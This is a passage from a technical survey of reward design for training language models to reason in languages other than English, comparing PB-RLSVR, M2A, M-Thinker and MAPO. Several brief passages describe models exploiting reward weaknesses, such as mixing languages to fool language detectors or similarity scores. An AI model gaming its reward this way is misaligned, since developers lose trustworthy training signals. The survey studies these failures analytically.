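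The studies used different scorers and tasks, and a judge may behave differently when it compares two answers side by side than when it scores each alone. None of the studies supports a general rule that scorers favour English. A developer who wants to train on groups of mixed-language traces would have to measure how much their own scorer's scores shift with language, for instance by scoring the same traces in translation.

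Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that subtracting each language's average offset reduced the differences in pass rates by 61%. However, this correction requires knowing which language a text is in. When they put an English wrapper around Hindi prompts, a language detector labelled 44% of them as English, and the pass rate under the English pass mark rose from 50% to 75%. A model trained against the corrected score could exploit the same weakness by mixing languages. Similarity scores also need correcting, because they are biased towards the reference's language. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) adjusts them for each pair of languages.

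### Content or surface features?

A preference for English-style content is harder to measure, because researchers first need to know what a good answer looks like in another culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for this called CARB, with 8,576 prompts on the common knowledge, values, safety and language of ten cultures. A scorer must pick the one appropriate answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The best scorer, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%.

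The researchers then edited answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture to see what changed the scores. One edit changed the central cultural fact and made the answer wrong. The others removed the name of the culture, rephrased the answer or changed its language. A good scorer's scores should change a lot after the first edit and little after the rest. This was true of only three of the ten scorers, and the other seven were affected more by surface changes than by the error.

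A further test kept the prompt in one language, translated the answer into others and compared the scores. It measured consistency as $e^{-k|\Delta|}$, which equals 1 when the scores are identical. Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the score of a translated answer and that of an answer in the prompt's language, and $k$ sets how quickly consistency falls as the difference grows. One reward model was relatively consistent when the prompts were in Chinese, while two others showed a bias towards English. The bias therefore need not be towards English and may follow the languages that dominate each model's training data, but this test alone can't establish the cause.

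Translated benchmarks miss much of reward models' weakness outside English. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO using each of 17 reward models, then tested the resulting models on cultural questions. The reward models' scores on CARB explained more than 60% of the variation in performance, while their scores on M-RewardBench, a translated benchmark, explained less than 10%.

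Better training data can improve a scorer considerably. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write out cultural criteria before judging. Its accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB rose from 62.6% to 78.8%. When they retrained a competing method in a comparable setup, it reached 75.5%, so the data probably account for much of the gain.

CARB tests cultural knowledge rather than mathematical reasoning, and arithmetic doesn't vary between cultures. The editing experiment is still relevant to reasoning traces, because a scorer whose scores change more with wording than with a false statement could also rank a fluent wrong solution above an awkward correct one. But CARB has no pairs like traces B and C, which are both correct and differ only in method, so it can't show whether a scorer would rate the English-style solution higher.

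### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores every step of a trace, which gives training more to work with than a single score at the end. It learns from solutions whose steps carry labels, by minimising

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[y_k \log s_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-s_k)\big]$$

where $K$ is the number of steps, $y_k$ is 1 if step $k$ is correct and 0 if not, and $s_k$ is the model's estimated probability that the step is correct.

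Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, trained process reward models on two English datasets and their machine translations into German, Spanish, French, Russian, Swahili and Chinese. They tested the models in those seven languages and in Japanese, Bengali, Telugu and Thai. A separate model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the process reward model chose the one with the highest average step score. The table shows the results on MATH500 for solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

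| Way of choosing the answer | Average accuracy in 11 languages |
|---|---|
| A single solution, with no choice | 22.1% |
| Most common answer | 30.6% |
| Process reward model trained on English only | 40.9% |
| Process reward model trained on seven languages | 41.7% |

The model trained only on English captured nearly all of the benefit, which supports the view that judgements about mathematical steps carry over between languages. Training on seven languages added 0.8 points on average and 2.4 points in Swahili. Making even 1% of the training data English helped noticeably. Most of the gains came before the English share reached 50%, and accuracy declined slightly beyond that.

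Choosing among finished solutions is a gentler test than training on the scores. When Wang, Wu and colleagues used the seven-language scorer to train the Llama model with Proximal Policy Optimization, average accuracy on MGSM rose from 56.2% to 58.0%. The gain was uneven:

| Language of the question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English | 78.4% | 82.4% |
| Swahili | 33.6% | 41.2% |
| Thai | 56.8% | 56.8% |
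| Bengali | 45.2% | 40.4% |
| Average of the scorer's seven training languages | 64.2% | 67.7% |
| Average of the four other languages | 42.1% | 41.1% |

The seven languages in the scorer's training data gained 3.5 points on average, while the other four lost 1.0. The fall in Bengali amounts to 12 problems and could be partly chance, since each language had 250 problems and there was only one training run. But the pattern suggests that scores good enough for choosing an answer may not be good enough for training in a language missing from the scorer's training data.

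All the non-English steps in the scorer's training data were translated from English. The data included many Swahili solutions like trace B, but could include one like trace C only if an English solution had used the same method. The experiments measured whether the scorer found correct answers, but not whether it gave lower scores to those reached by unfamiliar methods.

### An English-trained model as the scorer

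Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, avoid multilingual preference data altogether. They start from a model that has already gone through DPO on English preferences, and turn the probability ratio from the DPO loss into a reward. To score an answer $y$ to a Swahili question $x$, they compute

$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid g(x))}{p_0(y \mid g(x))} - \alpha |y|$$

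Here $p$ and $p_0$ are again the probabilities after and before DPO, and $g(x)$ is the English version of the question with an instruction to answer in Swahili. The last term subtracts a penalty proportional to the answer's length $|y|$, because preference training tends to reward long answers.

With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that DPO made 20 times as likely scores 0.30 before the length penalty, and one that it made half as likely scores −0.07. For each question, the model writes ten answers in the user's language. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair for another round of DPO, with an added loss term that directly raises the probability of the higher-scoring one. The process can then repeat with the improved model.

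The reward agrees with GPT-4o more often when the question is in English. Yang and colleagues compared the two on 100 pairs of answers per language in Spanish, Russian, German and French. They agreed on 61% to 69% of pairs with the question in English, and on 54% to 57% with the question in its original language. When the researchers translated the answers into English before scoring them, agreement was 46% to 48%, no better than guessing. A reward model trained on natural multilingual preferences agreed with GPT-4o on 61% to 63% of pairs, but 100 pairs per language are too few to distinguish its performance from that of the reward with the English question.

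Two rounds of training raised Llama-3-8B's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo across English and those four languages from 13.7% to 26.4%, with GPT-4 as judge. With a correction for length, it rose from 12.3% to 18.2%. In a separate run with lower-resource languages, the uncorrected win rate rose from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai and from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. The tests used general instructions, so they don't show that the method improves mathematical reasoning.

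The method assumes that people's preferences in English also apply in Swahili, and that the model knows Swahili well enough for its probabilities to reflect quality. The small gain in Swahili may be a sign that the second assumption is weaker there. The evaluation can't show whether the first holds, because GPT-4's judgments may reflect the same English preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a biased reward would harm the result, and leave cultural differences to later work.

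People's preferences vary. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, found that one general reward model agreed with 64.1% of South African annotators' preferences but only 51.6% of Mexican annotators', barely above chance. They compared countries, not languages, and the conversations were about controversial subjects, on which people disagree more than they do about arithmetic. In a mathematical trace, preferences are more likely to concern the method and its presentation. If English annotators liked solutions that compute total sales and total cost first, the implicit reward would favour trace B over trace C in Swahili as well.

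## How is similarity to an English trace turned into a reward score?

Developers need an English reference trace and a way to measure how closely a trace in another language matches it. They can compare embeddings of the two traces, or have an AI judge count the intermediate results that both contain. They also have to decide how to combine this score with the reward for a correct answer. If they add the two, a wrong solution that follows the English steps can outscore a correct one that takes another route. Multiplying them, with a wrong answer counting as zero, prevents this, but similarity then no longer helps the model learn from failed attempts.

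PB-RLSVR, M2A and M-Thinker each give every output a score of its own, whereas MAPO and *Gained in Translation* (2026) compare outputs in pairs.

| Method | English reference | Measure of closeness | Role of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PB-RLSVR | Written by a much larger model | Two embedding similarities | Adds an approximate answer score |
| M2A | Supplied with the training data | Embedding similarity of the whole text and of each sentence | None |
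| M-Thinker | The model's own correct English solution | Share of intermediate results matched, according to an AI judge | Multiplies the similarity score |

### Adding answer and reasoning scores

PB-RLSVR stands for pivot-based reinforcement learning with semantically verifiable rewards, and the pivot is English. Faisal, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multilingual Reasoning with Verifiable Semantics from a High-Resource Expert Model*, used it to train two open models. For each question in, say, Spanish, the model writes a reasoning trace and an answer in Spanish. The researchers already have an English solution to the same question from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, and they compute

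$$R = \big(R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{direct}} + R_{\text{translated}}\big)\times R_{\text{format}}$$

The answer score comes from COMET, a machine-translation metric trained on human ratings. It treats the English answer as the source text and the model's answer as its translation. $R_{\text{direct}}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two reasoning traces, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. For $R_{\text{translated}}$, a translation model first turns the Spanish trace into English, so the comparison is between two English texts. The researchers use both because embedding models may represent the two languages differently, and translation models make mistakes. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise.

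The version of GRPO used here subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in similarity stay small even when every answer in the group is right.

The training questions came from NaturalReasoning, an English collection that covers arithmetic, logic and common sense. The researchers translated about 100,000 questions into each of eight languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Korean. A large part of the method's appeal is that it needs only a good English solution, since a program can't easily check the answers to many of these questions.

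The models were tested on MGSM and three other multilingual benchmarks, which cover logic, general knowledge and regional knowledge. The table gives the average scores.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 72.8 |
| Fine-tuning on translated English solutions | 53.0 | 76.0 |
| Proximal Policy Optimization with a general reward model | 52.0 | 74.9 |
| PB-RLSVR | 59.6 | 80.2 |

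The paper's abstract reports improvements of 16.41% and 10.17%. These are relative gains, equal to 8.4 percentage points for Llama and 7.4 for Qwen. The gap between languages also narrowed. Llama's accuracy on MGSM rose from 82.3% to 83.8% in English, and from an average of 70.6% to 82.0% in the other training languages. Both models also improved on a general test in all six languages excluded from training, including Swahili and Thai.

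To find out which part of the reward mattered, the researchers trained Llama with simpler versions:

| Answer score | Reasoning score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | COMET | 53.1 |
| COMET | Direct similarity | 57.7 |
| COMET | Similarity after translation | 58.0 |
| Direct similarity | Direct similarity | 57.4 |
| Similarity after translation | Similarity after translation | 57.3 |
| COMET | Both similarities | 59.6 |

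Changing how the answer is scored changed results by less than one point. Using embedding similarity instead of COMET to score the reasoning added between four and five points, so most of the benefit depends on how well the reward measures the reasoning.

These comparisons don't show that resemblance to English caused the gains. No run used GRPO with a plain reward for correct answers, and none used reference traces in another language. The baseline with a reward model is a poor substitute for a correctness reward because that model scores general quality, but it still came within 0.7 points of PB-RLSVR on MGSM for Qwen (89.7% against 90.4%). The references also carry knowledge from a stronger model. Fine-tuning on translated solutions partly controls for this, but the gap of 4.2 to 6.6 points could be due to the different kind of training.

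Nothing in the reward keeps the model in the user's language. An output that copied the English reference would get the highest possible score on both similarities. The sample outputs in the paper are in Spanish and Japanese, as they should be, but Faisal and colleagues report only accuracy, not language consistency.

#### When a wrong answer wins

Suppose trace D, the wrong Swahili solution to the tray problem, follows the English steps but ends with 4,200 − 3,600 = 500 instead of 600. The scores below are invented.

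| Trace | Answer | Answer score | Direct similarity | Similarity after translation | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (English steps) | 600 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 | +0.3 |
| C (profit per tray) | 600 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| D (English steps, wrong result) | 500 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

Trace D, which is wrong, outscores trace C, which is correct, so training makes C less likely and leaves D's probability unchanged. A wrong trace outscores a correct one whenever it gains more on the two similarities than it loses on the answer score. A strict check that gave wrong answers zero would fix this case by lowering D's reward to 1.7.

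Mistakes of this kind are common in arithmetic. In an example from the paper, a customer buys two boxes of doughnuts at $15 each and five single doughnuts at $1.50 each. The untrained model charged for only one of the single doughnuts and answered $31.50 instead of $37.50, although the rest of its solution matched the English reference. After training, the model calculated the cost of the boxes, the cost of the single doughnuts and the total in the same order as the reference.

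Whether embeddings can detect such mistakes depends on how the embedding model was trained. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) argues that an embedding used as a reward must reflect degrees of difference in meaning, not just a shared topic. The researchers trained their embedding model on pairs of texts in two languages and checked it on a small set of sentence pairs that ranged from equivalent to different. A subtraction error is hard for any such model to detect because it may change only one digit.

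### Removing the reward for copying English

M2A, the method in *Learn Globally, Speak Locally*, directly addresses the problem of copying the English reference. With plain cosine similarity, an exact copy scores 1, the maximum, while a Swahili translation usually scores lower because its embedding still carries some information about the language.

To correct for this, M2A also compares shuffled versions of the two texts:

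$$r_{\text{context}} = \max\big(\cos(z_o, z_y) - \cos(\tilde z_o, \tilde z_y) + 1,\; 0\big)$$

Here $z_o$ and $z_y$ are the embeddings of the output and the English reference. The marks above the second pair mean that both texts have been shuffled in the same way. Shuffling destroys most of the argument but keeps the vocabulary and the language. If two texts are similar only because they share words, the similarity survives the shuffling and the subtraction removes it. Some invented numbers show the effect:

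| Output | Similarity in order | Similarity when shuffled | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the English reference | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trace B, the same steps in Swahili | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Trace C, another method in Swahili | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Swahili text on the same topic with no argument | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The copy now scores no better than a text without an argument. A loose English paraphrase could still do well, however, if shuffling made it much less similar to the reference, so M2A needs a separate reward for language. (The 1 in the formula hardly matters under GRPO, because nearly every output receives it and it cancels out.)

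A second reward compares the texts sentence by sentence. M2A matches each sentence of the output to one in the English reference, keeping the order and choosing the matches with the highest total similarity. It then averages the scores over the output's sentences. A step that isn't in the reference lowers this average, but leaving out a reference step isn't penalized. Trace C's first sentence, the profit on one tray, has no good match in the reference, so it lowers Trace C's score.

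The full reward is the sum of the context score, the sentence score and 1 point for writing in the question's language. It doesn't check whether the answer is correct. The model learns correct mathematics only by imitating the references, either through this reward or through simultaneous supervised fine-tuning on the English solutions. Under M2A, trace D would score almost as high as trace B.

#### An unchanged average

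The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 mathematics problems, translating the questions but keeping the English solutions as references. The reinforcement learning was very small in scale, with two outputs per question, at most ten training steps, and a GRPO loss weight of 0.01.

| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K (English) | Joint accuracy on MGSM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 58.1% |
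| GRPO with rewards for correctness and format | 80.4% | 58.2% |
| Fine-tuning on English solutions | 87.2% | 21.9% |
| Fine-tuning on translated solutions | 56.5% joint (84.3% accuracy) | 45.0% |
| M2A | 87.3% | 58.1% |

M2A improved the model as much in English as fine-tuning on English solutions alone did, without that method's severe loss of language consistency. But joint accuracy on MGSM was exactly the same after training as before. So M2A preserved the model's performance in other languages while it learned from English solutions, but did not raise that performance on average.

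The average also hides large changes in individual languages:

| Language | Joint accuracy before | Joint accuracy after M2A |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 65.6% | 80.4% |
| Chinese | 69.2% | 78.3% |
| French | 62.4% | 71.2% |
| Thai | 68.8% | 66.0% |
| Bengali | 61.2% | 53.2% |
| Telugu | 29.6% | 14.9% |
| Swahili | 14.0% | 2.7% |

Accuracy rose slightly in German, Spanish and Japanese. It fell in four languages, all ones in which models usually reason less well, even though similarity rewards are supposed to help most where a model is weak.

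Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) state in *Show Your Work in Swahili* that Swahili accuracy dropped from 14.0% to between 2.1% and 3.7% while the outputs stayed in Swahili. The upper figure matches *Learn Globally, Speak Locally*, which reports 3.7% accuracy (about 9 of 250 problems, down from 35) and 88.3% language consistency. The lower figure may come from an earlier version of that paper, which, according to Lundin and colleagues, rewarded only the language of the output. If so, Swahili accuracy fell sharply even without a similarity reward. Fine-tuning on translated solutions also reduced accuracy in Swahili, Telugu and Bengali, so resemblance to English can't be the only cause.

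The best evidence for M2A's similarity rewards comes from an experiment that removed them. With only the language reward and fine-tuning, joint accuracy on MGSM was 53.8%. Adding the context score raised it to 57.5%, and adding the sentence score as well raised it to 58.1%, a total gain of 4.3 points from similarity in this set-up. The researchers did not test replacing the similarity rewards with a reward for correct answers while keeping the fine-tuning and the language reward, which would have shown whether English references improve accuracy more than rewarding correct answers does.

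#### GeoFact-X

*Learn Globally, Speak Locally* also introduced GeoFact-X, a benchmark for reasoning about facts instead of mathematics. It has about 600 questions for each of five countries: the United States, India, Japan, Kenya and Thailand. Each question appears in English, Hindi, Japanese, Swahili and Thai, and the topics include history, food, sport and religion. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the questions, answers and reference traces. Native or highly proficient speakers checked every item in the test set, which is 15% of the total.

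The benchmark scores both the answer and the reasoning. An answer is correct if it appears in a list of accepted answers. An AI judge scores the reasoning by comparing the trace with Gemini's reference trace, giving it up to 10 points, or zero if it is in the wrong language. Logical structure counts for 40% of the reasoning score and agreement with the key insights in the reference for 30%. The results are on a scale of 100.

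| Training | Reasoning score | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 26.2% |
| GRPO with rewards for correctness and format | 45.6 | 32.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.7 | 29.3% |
| M2A | 48.5 | 32.0% |

M2A had the best reasoning score, but it was also the only method rewarded for resembling Gemini's traces, and the judge measures something close to that resemblance. Its answers were no more accurate than those from training with an ordinary correctness reward. It did better (41.3% against 37.6%) on questions about the country where the language is spoken, such as questions about Kenya in Swahili, but slightly worse on the rest.

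In Swahili, M2A averaged 27.6% across the five countries, up from 22.1% before training, while the model trained with the correctness reward averaged 21.8%. Supervised fine-tuning did just as well, at 28.2%. The training set in this experiment contained Swahili reasoning traces, and learning from them directly may account for the whole gain.

### Similarity only for correct answers

M-Thinker, from *Think Natively*, gives credit for similarity only after an output has passed every other test:

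$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format or language is wrong} \\ a\,(1 + s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1. A correct output in the right language scores between 1 and 2. A wrong one scores 0 however closely it follows the English steps, so trace D could never score higher than trace C.

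The similarity score comes from an AI judge, DeepSeek-V3. Its instructions are to list the key intermediate results in the English trace, such as equations, calculated values and the final answer, and to look for a mathematical equivalent of each in the other trace. The score is

$$s = \frac{\text{number of English results matched}}{\text{number of key results in the English trace}}$$

This measure ignores wording, so copying English phrases doesn't raise the score. But the list always starts from the English trace, so a valid intermediate result that appears only in the Swahili trace adds nothing to the score.

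The researchers picked the English trace at random from the model's own correct attempts at the English version of the question. They expected the model to learn more easily from its own English reasoning than from a stronger model's. When they used solutions from DeepSeek-R1 as references instead, joint accuracy was 1.2 points lower.

Multiplying similarity by correctness removes the main advantage claimed for similarity rewards, which is that they help when every attempt fails. Apart from the penalties, the similarity term can then only rank correct solutions against each other. The researchers also trained only on questions for which the model had produced both right and wrong answers in eight attempts.

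#### Results and baselines

The researchers trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. They first fine-tuned the models on about 20,000 correct solutions in those languages and then ran GRPO. These are the results for the smaller model on the ten languages of MMATH after one round of training:

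| Training | Accuracy | Language consistency | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.32% | 21.04% | 11.53% |
| Correctness reward only | 50.04% | 15.48% | 8.08% |
| Correctness reward and a language bonus of 0.1 | 47.98% | 18.58% | 9.74% |
| M-Thinker without similarity | 35.78% | 95.80% | 34.43% |
| M-Thinker | 39.90% | 91.83% | 36.88% |

Most of the rise in joint accuracy comes from the penalty for using the wrong language. With a correctness reward alone, the model stopped using all five training languages, and the small bonus did not prevent this. With the penalty, it kept using those languages, but its accuracy fell by about 14 points. Adding the similarity term recovered about four of those points and raised joint accuracy by 2.45 points. A second round of training brought joint accuracy to 40.65%.

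Without the language penalty, the model could use English, and the similarity term made little difference to accuracy (50.52% with it, 50.04% without). English references therefore seem to help a model reason in other languages rather than make it better at mathematics in general.

The benefit also varied by language. In the five training languages, joint accuracy rose from 31.68% to 35.39%. In Arabic, which was not one of them, it fell from 19.76% to 6.39% because the model solved more problems but wrote fewer of its solutions in Arabic. The larger model, trained only with the similarity term, did not have this problem and reached 52.14% in Arabic.

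Adding a similarity score can lower accuracy if the judge is poor. When the researchers replaced DeepSeek-V3 with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, joint accuracy fell to 32.91%, below the 34.43% reached without a similarity score. Changing the judge therefore made more difference than removing the similarity score. These small differences should be read with some caution, because the researchers tested checkpoints every five steps late in training and looked for the best performance.

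For the 7-billion-parameter model, joint accuracy was 12.26% with the correctness reward, 45.01% with the small language bonus and 57.73% with M-Thinker. About four-fifths of M-Thinker's lead over the language bonus came from Korean and Arabic, where the bonus had failed to keep the model in the right language. In French, the scores were closer, at 60.5% for M-Thinker and 57.9% for the bonus. It isn't clear how much the similarity term contributed even to the French gap, because there is no version of this model without it for comparison.

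#### An independent test

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* retrained M-Thinker on different models and compared it with a correctness reward plus a language bonus of 0.1. The paper proposes a rival method, which is not part of this comparison. An output counted as being in the right language if at least 90% of its steps were in that language. The table shows joint accuracy on MMATH and on the mathematics part of MMLU-ProX, a multiple-choice test.

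| Model and test | Language bonus | M-Thinker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMATH | 20.2% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-ProX | 48.6% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMATH | 30.2% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-ProX | 74.2% | 66.1% |

M-Thinker was ahead in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, it gave slightly more correct answers, but too many of its solutions mixed languages. In French, 79.6% of its answers were correct and only 58.4% were both correct and sufficiently French.

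This mixing got past the language check in training. The researchers attribute it to the similarity term, since the model can match more of the English results by using its stronger English or Chinese reasoning. The same kind of check worked well without a similarity reward.

A stricter language standard shows how much M-Thinker mixes languages. As the required share of steps in the user's language rose from 80% to 95%, M-Thinker's joint accuracy on MMATH fell from 38.2% to 22.9%. With the language bonus alone, joint accuracy fell only from 31.6% to 27.2%. M-Thinker is therefore the better of the two only for users who don't mind some English in the reasoning.

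### A correct answer by another route

In M-Thinker, a correct solution can get a low similarity score if it doesn't follow the English method. Suppose the judge finds three key results in the English tray solution: sales of 4,200, a cost of 3,600 and a profit of 600. Trace C matches only the profit, one result out of three, so its similarity is about 0.3. Trace B matches all three, and its similarity is 0.9 after allowing for some error by the judge.

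Both traces are correct and in Swahili, so B earns 1.9 and C earns 1.3. Whether training makes C more or less likely depends on the other outputs in the group:

| Group | Average reward | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1.6 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| B, C and two wrong answers | 0.8 | +1.33 | +0.60 |

In the group of two, the model learns to avoid C, even though it is correct. Adding two wrong answers lowers the average enough that C is above it, but B's advantage is still more than twice C's. A plain correctness reward would give both B and C an advantage of 0 in the group of two and +1 in the larger group.

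The same calculation applies to the groups of eight that M-Thinker uses. If one output is like C and every other correct output is like B, C stays above average when at most five of the eight are correct and falls below average when six or more are. So the reward discourages other methods only once the model is fairly good at a problem, which is also when an English guide is least necessary.

M-Thinker delays this effect by selecting questions that initially get both right and wrong answers. But the model goes through these questions 15 times in each round, and groups with only correct answers can become more common as it improves. If B had a similarity of 0.90 and C 0.89, their advantages in a group of two would still be +1 and −1, so an unreliable judge's scores could determine which correct solution the model learns.

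A preference for B could help, because the model may make fewer mistakes when it follows steps it has seen many times in English. The gains in M-Thinker's training languages are consistent with that. Ki and colleagues used similarity to choose among finished solutions, and they call this approach competitive but not universally effective. The PB-RLSVR, M2A and M-Thinker studies report accuracy but don't count how many different methods the models used before and after training, so they can't show whether solutions like C became rarer.

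#### A Swahili reference, or only the English answer

Changing the language of the reference doesn't by itself remove the preference for English methods. Lundin and colleagues compare Swahili traces with Swahili references, using

$$R = g\,(0.5\,a + 0.25\,c)$$

where $g$ is 1 if the format is right and 0 if not, $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ measures how many short sequences of characters and words the trace shares with the reference. The researchers chose this simple overlap, known as ChrF++, because a model in training might find ways to fool a learned similarity score. They also wanted to reward good Swahili separately from correctness. If $c$ runs from 0 to 1, a well-formed output with a correct answer earns at least 0.5 and one with a wrong answer at most 0.25.

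The references, however, are machine translations of English solutions, made with instructions to keep the structure of the reasoning the same. In the tray example, the reference would be trace B. Trace C would lose points for its method, and a reworded version of B would lose some for its wording. The best model trained this way solved 79.2% of a set of Swahili school problems, up from 27.2% for the base model. Lundin and colleagues did not train a version without the overlap score, so the result doesn't show what that score contributed.

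*Align to the Pivot* (2026) still uses English as the guide but compares only final answers. The model translates the question into English and answers it in both languages. It earns 1 if the answers agree, 0.1 if they differ and 0 if the format is wrong. A separate penalty limits how far the model drifts during training. The reward needs no answer key and doesn't depend on which method a trace uses. If the model's English answer to the tray question is 600, traces B and C earn 1 and trace D earns 0.1. But if the model mistakenly answers 500 in English, trace D earns 1 and the two correct traces earn 0.1.

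## How do pairwise preferences based on translation work?

Some methods rank a model's solutions instead of scoring each one. The model writes several solutions in, say, Swahili, a scorer picks whichever of two is closer in meaning to an English solution, and training makes the model more likely to produce the closer one. MAPO uses a translation model as the scorer and doesn't check the final answers. SP3F, the method in *Gained in Translation*, uses an AI judge that is given the English solution. It also adds separate rewards for a correct answer and for writing in the user's language. Both methods have raised accuracy in mathematics, but closeness to English seems to account for only part of the gains.

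### Ranking instead of scoring

M-Thinker's judge can score each output separately because it counts matching results. Closeness in meaning has no natural scale, and it is easier to say which of two texts is closer to a third. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on 6,423 pairs of responses in 47 language varieties. The judges did significantly better when they compared two responses side by side, though people still did better. The study examined whether responses sounded native, so it only indirectly supports ranking mathematical solutions.

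A ranking discards the size of the difference, so a solution that is barely closer to the English one is preferred just as strongly as one that is far closer. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation, since eight outputs make 28 pairs.

### MAPO

She and colleagues measure closeness with NLLB, an open translation model with 600 million parameters. They give it a Swahili solution $y$ and calculate how likely it would be to produce a particular English solution $e$ as the translation:

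$$P(e \mid y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(e_t \mid e_1, \dots, e_{t-1},\, y)$$

Here $e_t$ is token number $t$ of the English solution, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The translation model assigns a probability to each token of the English solution, given the Swahili solution and the preceding English tokens, without writing a translation of its own. When the Swahili solution contains the same steps, the English tokens are easy to predict.

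In one of the paper's examples, 182 students want mashed potatoes on the menu, and 166 more students than that want bacon. The model's English solution added the numbers and got 348, but its Chinese solution subtracted them and got 16. After training, the Chinese solution also added them. The paper gives the "perplexity" of the English solution as 2.65 before training and 0.97 after. Perplexity can't be below 1, so these are probably average negative log-probabilities. If so, the typical probability of an English token rose from about 7% to 38%.

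These probabilities are hard to compare across questions. If every token has a probability of one half, an English solution of 20 tokens has a probability of about one in a million, and one of 60 tokens about one in $10^{18}$. MAPO therefore ranks only solutions to the same question, in the same language, against the same English text. With $n$ solutions there are $n(n-1)/2$ ranked pairs, which become the training data for DPO. The researchers then generate new solutions with the improved model, rank them and train again, for three rounds in total.

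She and colleagues also tried Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses the translation probability directly as a reward. PPO scored lower than DPO, but it updated only a small set of added weights, while DPO updated the whole model. The first version of the paper also reports DPO with the same restriction as PPO. In that comparison, average accuracy outside English was 50.4% for DPO and 49.0% for PPO on one test, and 36.9% for DPO and 40.9% for PPO on another. MAPO's results are therefore not good evidence that ranking answers by translation probability works better than using the probability as a reward.

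#### Wrong English solutions

MAPO does not filter the English solutions for correctness. She and colleagues describe no such check, and they present the method's lack of need for annotated reasoning as an advantage. They took the training questions from NumGLUE, a collection of arithmetic problems. Their main model, MathOctopus-7B, answered only 46.9% of NumGLUE test questions correctly in English, so about half of its reference traces may have been wrong.

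A correct English solution can also lead to a bad ranking, as it can with PB-RLSVR. In the tray example, almost every token of the English solution is easy to predict from trace D, which gets only the last subtraction wrong, while the correct trace C never mentions the total sales or the total cost. The translation model would probably rank B first, D second and C last. The three resulting pairs teach different things:

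| Preferred | Other | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| B | D | A correct solution over a wrong one |
| B | C | One correct method over another |
| D | C | A wrong solution over a correct one |

*CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) counted how often MAPO's pairs ranked a correct solution above a wrong one. For three small models, the shares were 7%, 17% and 13%, compared with 14%, 13% and 9% for random pairs. Random pairs ranked the wrong solution first as often as the right one, so between 72% and 82% of them must have contained two right or two wrong solutions. Most of MAPO's pairs probably did too, so they taught the models little about correctness.

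#### Results

MathOctopus-7B is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on GSM8K solutions translated into nine languages. She et al. built a stronger model, MistralMathOctopus-7B, in a similar way. They compared MAPO with fine-tuning each model on its own correct solutions. One of the tests, MSVAMP, has 1,000 short arithmetic problems in each of ten languages.

| Model and test | Before | Fine-tuned on own correct solutions | MAPO |
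|---|---|---|---|
| MathOctopus-7B, MSVAMP | 41.2% | 48.7% | 57.4% |
| MathOctopus-7B, MGSM | 39.5% | 34.4% | 41.6% |
| MistralMathOctopus-7B, MSVAMP | 59.0% | 66.0% | 74.6% |
| MistralMathOctopus-7B, MGSM | 58.0% | 55.4% | 67.3% |

MathOctopus-7B improved by 16.2 points on MSVAMP but only 2.1 on MGSM. Most of the MGSM gain came from Japanese and Chinese, which rose by 10 and 8 points. Accuracy fell from 43.2% to 40.8% in French, a difference of six problems, and from 52.0% to 45.6% in English, a difference of 16. In the round-by-round results from She and colleagues, average MGSM accuracy after the first round of training was 38.4%, slightly below where it started. The overall gain on MGSM may be small because the model had already learned from solutions to problems like those in the GSM8K test set, from which MGSM is drawn.

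The researchers also needed new questions because of that earlier training. When they built preference pairs from the GSM8K training questions instead, MSVAMP accuracy fell from 41.2% to 31.6%. The model had nearly memorised how to solve those problems, so its samples were too alike to rank usefully. Only 575 of 1,000 sampled GSM8K questions had more than five distinct solutions, compared with 895 for NumGLUE, according to the first version of She and colleagues' paper.

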